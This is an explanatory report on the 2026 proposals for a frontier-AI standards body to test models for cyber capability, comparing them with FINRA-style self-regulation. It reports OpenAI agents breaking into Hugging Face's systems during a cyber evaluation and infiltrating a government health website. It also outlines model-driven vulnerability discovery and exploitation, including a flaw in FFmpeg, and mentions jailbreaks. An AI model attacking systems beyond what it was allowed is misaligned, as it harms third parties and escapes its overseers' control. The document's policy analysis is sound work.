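# Standards bodies for AI cybersecurity risks: the proposals and how they compare with existing safety organisations

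## Why AI cyber capability led to calls for a standards body

A standards body writes the requirements or test methods that others use to judge a product or a firm. Some also do the judging. Water pipes, electrical appliances and radio transmitters all have such standards. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies, US officials and outside experts proposed a body to do similar work for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. It would test a model for dangerous abilities before the developer releases it.

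Most of the urgency behind calls for a standards body comes from the threat of cyberattacks. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis treats cybersecurity as a risk that has already arrived, and nuclear and biological threats as risks that may soon emerge. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose models such a body would test. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an advisory body that watches for threats to global markets, warned G20 finance ministers that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, as Muncaster reported in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (2026). By then, OpenAI agents had compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation, a test of how well a model finds or exploits weaknesses in computer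 systems. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### How a general model finds and exploits a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch (a corrective update) exists for it.

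Finding a vulnerability is largely a matter of reading code and trying things out, which general models now do well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a weakness might be, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats, much as it would if a programmer asked it to fix a crash. It then either reports that there is no bug or describes the bug and provides a sample exploit. Many copies work in parallel on different files, starting with those the model has ranked as most likely to contain a flaw, and a final copy filters out trivial findings.

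One of the flaws found, in the video library FFmpeg, shows how reading code can reveal bugs that random testing misses. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of pixels. Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535, and the software uses that number to mean "no slice here yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the counter never reaches 65,535. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last slice gets the number that marks an empty position. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for a real neighbour and writes outside its own memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. It survived years of fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of random files and watch for crashes. Carlini and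 colleagues do not rate the flaw as critical and doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack on it.

Building a working attack is usually harder than finding the flaw, and Anthropic's models improved at it abruptly. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check very few of them because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched when Anthropic published. The best support in the report is a review of 198 cases by security contractors whom Anthropic hired, who agreed exactly with the model's severity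 rating in 89% of them.

### The same ability serves defenders and attackers

Cyber capability is called "dual use" because it helps both defenders and attackers. For example, a maintainer can use a bug report with a sample exploit to write a patch, but a criminal can use the same report to break in. Carlini and colleagues found that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching also made it better at exploiting. Even a finished patch can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, and machines remain vulnerable until they install it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls this period the "patch gap".

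Developers respond with safeguards (refusal training, filters and access limits) that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities. But a security team testing its own network makes much the same requests as an intruder. Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. OpenAI therefore vets people as well as requests. It began a trial of this approach with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now runs a programme called Daybreak with two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attack work. Its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, went to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla has begun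 to fix, and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol produced exploits for 166 on the same setup, by OpenAI's own count, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026).

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead eventually, because fuzzers also raised fears of helping attackers and then became a standard defensive tool, though they concede that attackers could lead in the short term. But a fuzzer only produces crashes, which a skilled person still has to turn into attacks. Mythos Preview can do both steps, which weakens the analogy.

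### An ability that nobody has to design

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and only a month earlier Anthropic had described its then-current model as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to identify vulnerabilities, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work*, and it trains its "Cyber" models for this work. The Anthropic case is the one that matters for oversight, because if a firm can produce a better attacker while trying to build a better programmer, regulators can learn little from its stated purpose and somebody has to test the finished model. This explains the interest in pre-release review, in which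 outsiders test a model during a fixed period before it becomes available. The main proposals set that period at up to 30 days.

### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by dangerous capability, in December 2023. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical, the top level, if it can find and exploit zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

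In November 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected its models to reach that level soon. On 5 February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its tests: professional-level hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench, which involves attacking real web applications; and a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model attempts a whole operation. OpenAI acknowledges that the puzzles follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the range had no active defenders. It had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough, yet that model scored 87% on CVE-Bench, OpenAI's test of consistency, only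 slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex's 90%.

Astra followed within the year. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, the same wording it had used earlier for the level below. On 1 September, it said the model had reached Critical. The evidence was stronger than in February because experts had tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it had built working exploit chains from previously unknown flaws in both. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted, and published its *Safety overview* (2026).

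Nine months earlier, Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). OpenAI said in September that strengthened safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. That may well be right, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development for weeks to strengthen them. But OpenAI itself wrote the risk scale, organised the capability tests, judged the safeguards and chose the release date.

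### Five jobs that people often confuse

An outside body could take over some or all of this work. It could have up to five distinct jobs: writing a standard, testing against it, certifying the result, accrediting the testers, and enforcing the standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines most of these jobs. "Conformity assessment" is the general term for checking that a product or firm meets a standard.

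A standard for water pipes, for example, sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the method for testing this. A laboratory tests a sample and reports the result, but does not formally state that the pipe conforms. Certification is a written statement that it does, made by an assessor independent of both the maker and the user. An accreditor examines the laboratory or the certifier and attests that it is competent and independent. Bad pipes can still be sold unless someone has the power to stop them. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission backs independent testing with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system.

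Carnahan and Phelps call it a supplier's declaration when the maker issues the statement itself, and OpenAI's Critical rating comes close to that. Such declarations, they write, generally suit cases where the consequences of failure are low, or where penalties and recalls back the declaration. The consequences are unlikely to be low for a model that can break into many well-protected systems. Carnahan and Phelps also warn in their primer against standards that cover only part of the danger. A standard for a coffee pot's cord cannot show that the pot is electrically safe if it ignores the heating element. Similarly, a hacking benchmark limited to web applications does not measure a model's ability to attack other systems.

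The term "standards body" can refer to organisations with different jobs. Hassabis wants an organisation that writes the tests and helps to run them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards for the firms that audit AI developers, accredit those firms, and fine them or withdraw their credentials after serious violations. Because it would oversee auditors, it would not need to test models itself.

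### From voluntary code to licence

Each job can be done voluntarily or required by law. Under a voluntary industry code, firms promise to follow certain practices and can stop when they like. Governments can also take a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but as the National Law Review points out, the order expressly creates no permitting requirement. A voluntary scheme can still be strict. No manufacturer has to join the US energy-efficiency programme ENERGY STAR, but one that wants the label needs independent certification. The pressure to join comes from customers who look for the label, and it is unclear how many buyers of AI models would look for one.

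Self-regulatory organisations (SROs) are funded by an industry, and write and enforce rules for their members. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices US brokers under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agency acts as a backstop regulator, which in this report means a public authority that can approve, overrule or replace an SRO's decisions. Without a backstop regulator, the firms that fund an SRO have the final say over it. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that industry and the administration would converge on a FINRA-style regulator. By late September, the companies that had first wanted federal oversight were planning a body of their own, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

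At the far end, companies need a licence from a government agency to sell a product, as they do for new drugs from the US Food and Drug Administration. The Federal Communications Commission uses a mixed system, requiring certification for radio transmitters but letting private organisations it has approved do the certifying. Hassabis's plan would move towards licensing over time. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, and later they would have to pass the assessment before deploying them in the US market. A compulsory pass would in effect be a licence, even if a private body granted it. Public control adds force and some independence from the industry, but it usually makes the process slower. It does not rule out regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees rather than the public.

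### One version on one day

Certification programmes mostly serve mass-produced goods. Pipes from one production line are much alike, so testing a sample provides evidence about the rest, and periodic rechecks, which Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance, catch any drift. This approach suits AI models poorly, partly because a test result can apply to only one configuration. OpenAI measured how often its models carry out risky requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways around a login. GPT-5.6 with its standard guardrails completed 1.5% of them, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). A certification of the guarded version based on the 1.5% result would cover its safeguards but provide little evidence of what the model could do if a user got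 past them.

Tests also become outdated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits from known flaws. A perfect score is the extreme case of saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recently publicized flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

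Any arrangement, from a voluntary code to a licensing agency, has to keep up with rapid gains in AI cyber capability, and this is hardest for slow ones. A licensing agency that took a year to review each model and started with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 would have been finishing its review of that model, which was below High, when Astra was already on sale. Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every quarter. Even that may be slow, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical in August 2026 and its successor Critical in early November. A voluntary code can change faster, but it gives no one the power to make a developer submit a model for retesting.

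A model's evaluations and uses also change after launch. The change log of Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) records updated alignment evaluations on 22 September and, on 29 September, a new appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The appendix was added 26 days after Astra's release, which is less time than the main proposals allow for a single review.

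## The 2026 proposals and how they differ

Between June and October 2026, US politicians and AI companies produced seven plans for outside oversight of frontier models. All seven would have someone other than the developer assess models, but they differ on who should do it and what should happen when a model does badly.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director uses the test results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give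 the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it next.

The 30 days end when the model goes to those partners, which may be well before the public launch. The order sets no pass mark, so a developer could still release a model that alarmed the testers.

Keeping the tests classified prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also means they learn only what officials choose to tell them about how the government judged their models. The administration says it went no further than a voluntary scheme because it does not want to stifle American AI companies with burdensome regulation.

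Industry had pushed for an even lighter order. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

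### Washington improvises

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The government believed it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that it did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that models already on the market carried the same risks.

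The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' return, with no established rules or protocol, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department.

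The US government could already use export-control law to take a model off the market, but it had no published test and no procedure for a company to return its model to the market. This probably explains some of the companies' enthusiasm for a standards body. A firm that can lose its best product overnight has a commercial reason to prefer a known test with a time limit. Hassabis told Axios that the crackdown on Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

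### Amodei's aviation regulator

Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked for a binding version of the same power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants frontier models regulated the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Airlines cannot fly an aircraft type that the FAA has not certified, and the agency can ground one that turns out to be unsafe.

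Amodei's plan would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party would have to test it for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government would review the results and could block the release, or reverse it if the model was already out. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei leaves open whether the tester would be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to secure their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and promptly report safety incidents.

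Amodei's best argument is about timing. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so early rules might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore campaigned for transparency laws, including SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. He thinks Mythos Preview ended that uncertainty, because lawmakers can now aim at a specific danger. This argument works well for cyberattacks but less well for the other risks he lists, since he says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind.

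The plan also depends on Congress, because the form of organisation Amodei chose from those on offer cannot start without a law. He chose it even though he warns that political institutions move slowly and that AI could change completely in the years a law can take.

### Altman's international forum

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has mostly pushed for an international body. In February he told a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI that could respond rapidly to change, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. AI executives discussed Altman's idea with heads of state at the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

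Sam Altman set out his proposal in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would agree on standards, publish impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

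Altman favours this form because he thinks no single country should dominate AI and governments should not leave the standards to the companies. *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that he made the second point to the G7 leaders. Because the forum offers a reward for compliance, it could influence countries where no US agency has authority. But the reward only matters to those who need American models. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that within weeks the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

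The computer scientist Wendy Hall and her co-writers accept that such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, they call instead for an international agency, so that a handful of companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's direction.

Within the United States, OpenAI proposes less strict oversight than Amodei does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator cannot block a release under OpenAI's plan, which was published eight days before Amodei's essay. The institute adds that most of what the plan needs to function does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. OpenAI expects state laws in California, New York and Illinois to form a common baseline, followed by a national standard and then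 a global framework. Lehane (2026) calls this approach "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

In mid-July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described Amodei, Altman and Hassabis as converging on similar proposals, each with a body that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. The three do agree on testing by outsiders, but OpenAI's own paper does not support the claim that all three want a body with the power to limit access.

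### Hassabis's design, step by step

In an essay published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes that the United States set up a Standards Body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA. He does not name the federal overseer. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and he told Axios that independent members should hold a majority. Most of the money would come from industry, because the body would have to pay for large amounts of computing power and compete with AI companies for staff.

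The body then chooses a set of benchmarks to decide which models to test. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not the developer publishes its weights. Models below the thresholds, including most of those built by start-ups and universities, are exempt. A company with a Frontier-class model becomes a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, vet key staff, maintain strong internal cybersecurity and fund safety research. Hassabis expects companies to want the label for its prestige.

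Labs would then voluntarily share a model for review up to 30 days before release. As with the June order, this is a maximum, so a lab that shared its model three days before launch would still comply with the wording. The Standards Body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests related to national security. The tests would cover cyberattack, biological threats and other serious dangers. For agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, the tests could also check for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails.

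Hassabis adds good practices to the same assessment, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning readable. These are a different kind of requirement, since a model can watermark every image and still be able to hack into a bank. A single overall pass would therefore hide the most important result.

The labs would help write the first tests. Later the body would build held-out tests, which it would keep secret from developers so that they could not train models to pass them. It would revise the tests regularly and could encourage a market of outside auditors to help.

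Labs would have to pass the assessment once it had proved "effective and robust". They would also work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release. If the danger grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs.

The change from a voluntary to a compulsory scheme is the weakest part of the design, because Hassabis does not say who would decide that the assessment works, what evidence they would need, or when they would have to decide. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the press that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Kahn reports that Bengio also asked for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

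Hassabis argues that because nobody knows how the technology will develop, the rules have to come from a technical body that can revise its tests quickly and tighten its demands as new dangers appear. He told Axios that within 18 months, today's cyber capabilities and much worse biological and nuclear ones could be in open-source models beyond any government's control. He wanted the body operating before the end of the year.

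Kahn also makes a political argument for him. The Trump administration had repeatedly rejected licensing, so it was most likely to approve a body that started out voluntary, stood at some distance from the government and cost taxpayers little. Early reactions fit this view. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, said it was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

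### The White House draft and how it stalled

Within a week of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a self-regulatory body of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would oversee the new body. Kahn, who relays the report, explains that the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That authority is a good reason to choose the SEC, but Congress wrote it for the securities industry, and the agency's staff are experts in markets, not hacking.

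The choice also moved AI oversight away from the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. According to Kahn, observers believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle between departments over which should lead on AI.

The draft never became an order. Stan reports that it failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李's more detailed account in the Chinese financial press, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and the process stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government took further action. Both accounts draw on the same story in The Information, which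 relies on unnamed people, so they do not confirm each other. They are compatible, since opposition from two such powerful executives could easily have cost the draft its support.

### SAFA: the companies go ahead alone

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing a joint standards body before 12 September, when Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Musk suggested that competing labs test one another's models before release, which would not require a new institution.

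The plan was given a working name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), on 24 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details of SAFA's design come from unnamed people, and some may have changed since.

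SAFA would reportedly support third-party testing before a model is deployed, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for outside auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

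It is still undecided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models, 李 reports. Some want further tests on top of CAISI's. The group had not decided how the two organisations would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

If SAFA only qualifies auditors, an outside firm examines the model and SAFA's founders are one step removed from the result. If SAFA runs the tests itself, an organisation created by three developers grades those developers' products, with no backstop regulator above it. But a body with its own testers would find out much sooner that a test had stopped working.

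SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay outside the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The founders would therefore help decide when their competitors come under the rules. The head of the Canadian company Cohere has already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". In September Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs coordinate on safety standards, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission answered that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, as Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) records.

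The reported candidates for senior posts suggest that the founders want credibility with the federal government, even without a legal tie to it. They include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science policy office, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. For scientific adviser, the group has considered Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive but had not contacted everyone on the list.

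The best reason for SAFA is that it can start without Congress or the White House, neither of which was acting. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the companies had reason to think the next incident would happen before a law passed. But Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on frontier safety and industry standards. One participant in the Forum's work doubted that another such organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to worries about risk.

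### Cantwell's alternative

According to MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed on 7 October that a public agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The dangers she lists include AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure testing environments.

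Government and independent experts would test these systems continuously, and independent auditors would check that a developer met the federal requirements before it released a model. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need and report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards or loss of control over an agent.

Cantwell argues that managing these risks requires clear standards, continuous testing and reporting of serious failures. NIST is a sensible place to set the standards, because it earns nothing from selling AI models and CAISI is already part of it. But CAISI had just lost its director, and the people planning SAFA doubted that CAISI could keep up. NIST would need far more money and staff, and Cantwell's outline, as reported, does not explain where they would come from.

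The framework also covers child protection, workers, and human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit. Each of these may deserve a law, but combining them makes the bill bigger and adds opponents. Senators had already left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

### What has happened since October

The US government has continued to rely on voluntary agreements. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed one of these, the White House Accord on internal controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They include SAFA's three founders, which may therefore have to choose their auditors before SAFA can decide what qualifies an auditor.

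On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company operating in the country, including independent evaluation of models, with a new regulator and significant penalties. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into an OpenAI agent that had infiltrated a government health website. The announcement gives no start date and no threshold for which models it covers (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026).

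### Who could stop a release

Of the seven American plans, only Amodei's would clearly let a public authority stop a dangerous release from the day the scheme began.

| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who tests | Who pays | Who oversees | Can it block a release? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | NSA director sets the threshold for coverage; no pass mark | Federal government | Federal budget | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency | No | Framework due by 1 August 2026 |
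| Amodei, 10 June | Not specified | Government agency, or private testers it authorises | Not specified | Federal government | Yes, and it can reverse one | When Congress passes a law |
| Altman, July | US-led international forum | Not specified; the forum analyses capabilities and risks | Not specified | Governments, with independent experts | No such power described; it can reward compliance with access | No date |
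| Hassabis, 14 July | The Standards Body | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | Federal government; agency not named | Not at first; later a pass is compulsory | Voluntary stage hoped for by end of 2026; compulsory stage undated |
| White House draft, July | A self-regulatory body | Not reported | Not reported | SEC | Not reported | Stalled |
| SAFA, September | SAFA | Third parties; SAFA's own role undecided | Not reported | No government body | Powers not set out | Hoped for by end of 2026 or early 2027 |
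| Cantwell, 7 October | NIST | Government and independent experts | Not specified | Federal government | Audit required before release; penalty not specified | When Congress passes a law |

The proposals that can start quickly have no power to stop anyone, because that power would have to come from Congress. Hassabis tries to get around this by starting with a voluntary scheme and making it compulsory later, so whether his design is better than Amodei's depends mostly on whether the scheme would ever become compulsory. The record since July is discouraging. Federal oversight, which was supposed to make the rules binding, was dropped within about two months, leaving only the part that the companies can run themselves. Oversight could return after a serious incident. The June order against Anthropic showed that the federal government acts quickly when it is alarmed, but also that it does so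 badly without a procedure.

The proposals also disagree about when the checking should happen. The June order and Hassabis's review concentrate on the last weeks before a release. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, so a review tied to the release date could have come too late. Cantwell's continuous testing would cover that earlier period, as would Amodei's September proposal to give outside evaluators permanent access to check a company's safety measures. Neither removes the problem entirely, because a standards body that ran its own cyber evaluations would have to keep the models it was testing from doing the same thing.

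## How financial self-regulation works, and where it failed

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit corporation with powers that usually belong to governments. It can demand a brokerage's records, fine the firm or expel it, and expulsion in practice puts the firm out of business. FINRA says it oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people. This mix of private organisation and public power appeals to people who want something between a free market in frontier AI and direct government control. Besides Hassabis and Bessent, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts Senator Dave McCormick among the supporters of a FINRA for AI.

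### From trade association to regulator

Congress created the SEC in 1934 but let the stock exchanges keep governing their own members. That left out the over-the-counter market, where thousands of dealers across the country traded by telephone. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed these dealers to form associations that would write rules and discipline members under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the following year. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted the industry to lead and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", according to an essay on AI regulation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

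Membership was voluntary at first, but Congress gave firms a strong reason to join by letting NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. A firm that stayed out paid the same prices as the public and could hardly make a living selling new share issues. After more than four decades of voluntary membership, Congress passed a law in 1983 that made it compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public. Hassabis wants his AI body to make the same move from voluntary to compulsory.

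In 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in how the exchanges and NASD policed their members, Congress gave the SEC more power to approve or change these bodies' rules and review their disciplinary decisions. The Cato Institute describes the government's growing role as the gradual "federalization" of self-regulation, in which the private body keeps doing the daily work but the agency increasingly decides the rules.

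NASD launched Nasdaq in 1971 to automate over-the-counter trading, and for about three decades it both owned the market and policed the dealers on it. It began selling Nasdaq in 2000. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, so firms that belonged to both NASD and the exchange no longer answered to two sets of examiners.

### One rule from draft to enforcement

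Some brokerages have long records of misconduct and recruit salespeople from firms that regulators have expelled. In May 2019 FINRA published a draft rule to deal with these brokerages and asked for comments. It revised the draft and filed it with the SEC in November 2020.

The SEC publishes each filing, collects its own comments, and decides whether the rule is consistent with securities law. It has 45 days, but can extend the deadline to 240. It approved this rule, number 4111, at the end of July 2021. The rule took effect in January 2022, 32 months after the first draft, and FINRA ran the first annual check that June.

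In the check, FINRA counts the problems on each firm's record, such as customer claims that the firm lost, actions by regulators, and staff who came from expelled firms. It compares the total with thresholds for firms of that size. If a firm exceeds them, FINRA's staff consider whether the numbers are misleading, and the firm has one chance to get back below the thresholds by cutting staff. After that, FINRA can label the firm "restricted" and make it deposit money in an account that it cannot draw on without permission. The firm can contest the decision at a fast-track hearing.

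In the first year, FINRA did not apply the label to any firm. Kahn reports that SLCG Economic Consulting, using public records, found at least 13 that should have received it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. FINRA may have had good reasons to clear some of the 13 at the second stage, but it is harder to believe that it had good reasons to clear them all. The rule applies a fixed numerical test but lets staff override the result. An AI body that could excuse a model after a bad score would face the same temptation.

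### Investigations, fines and appeals
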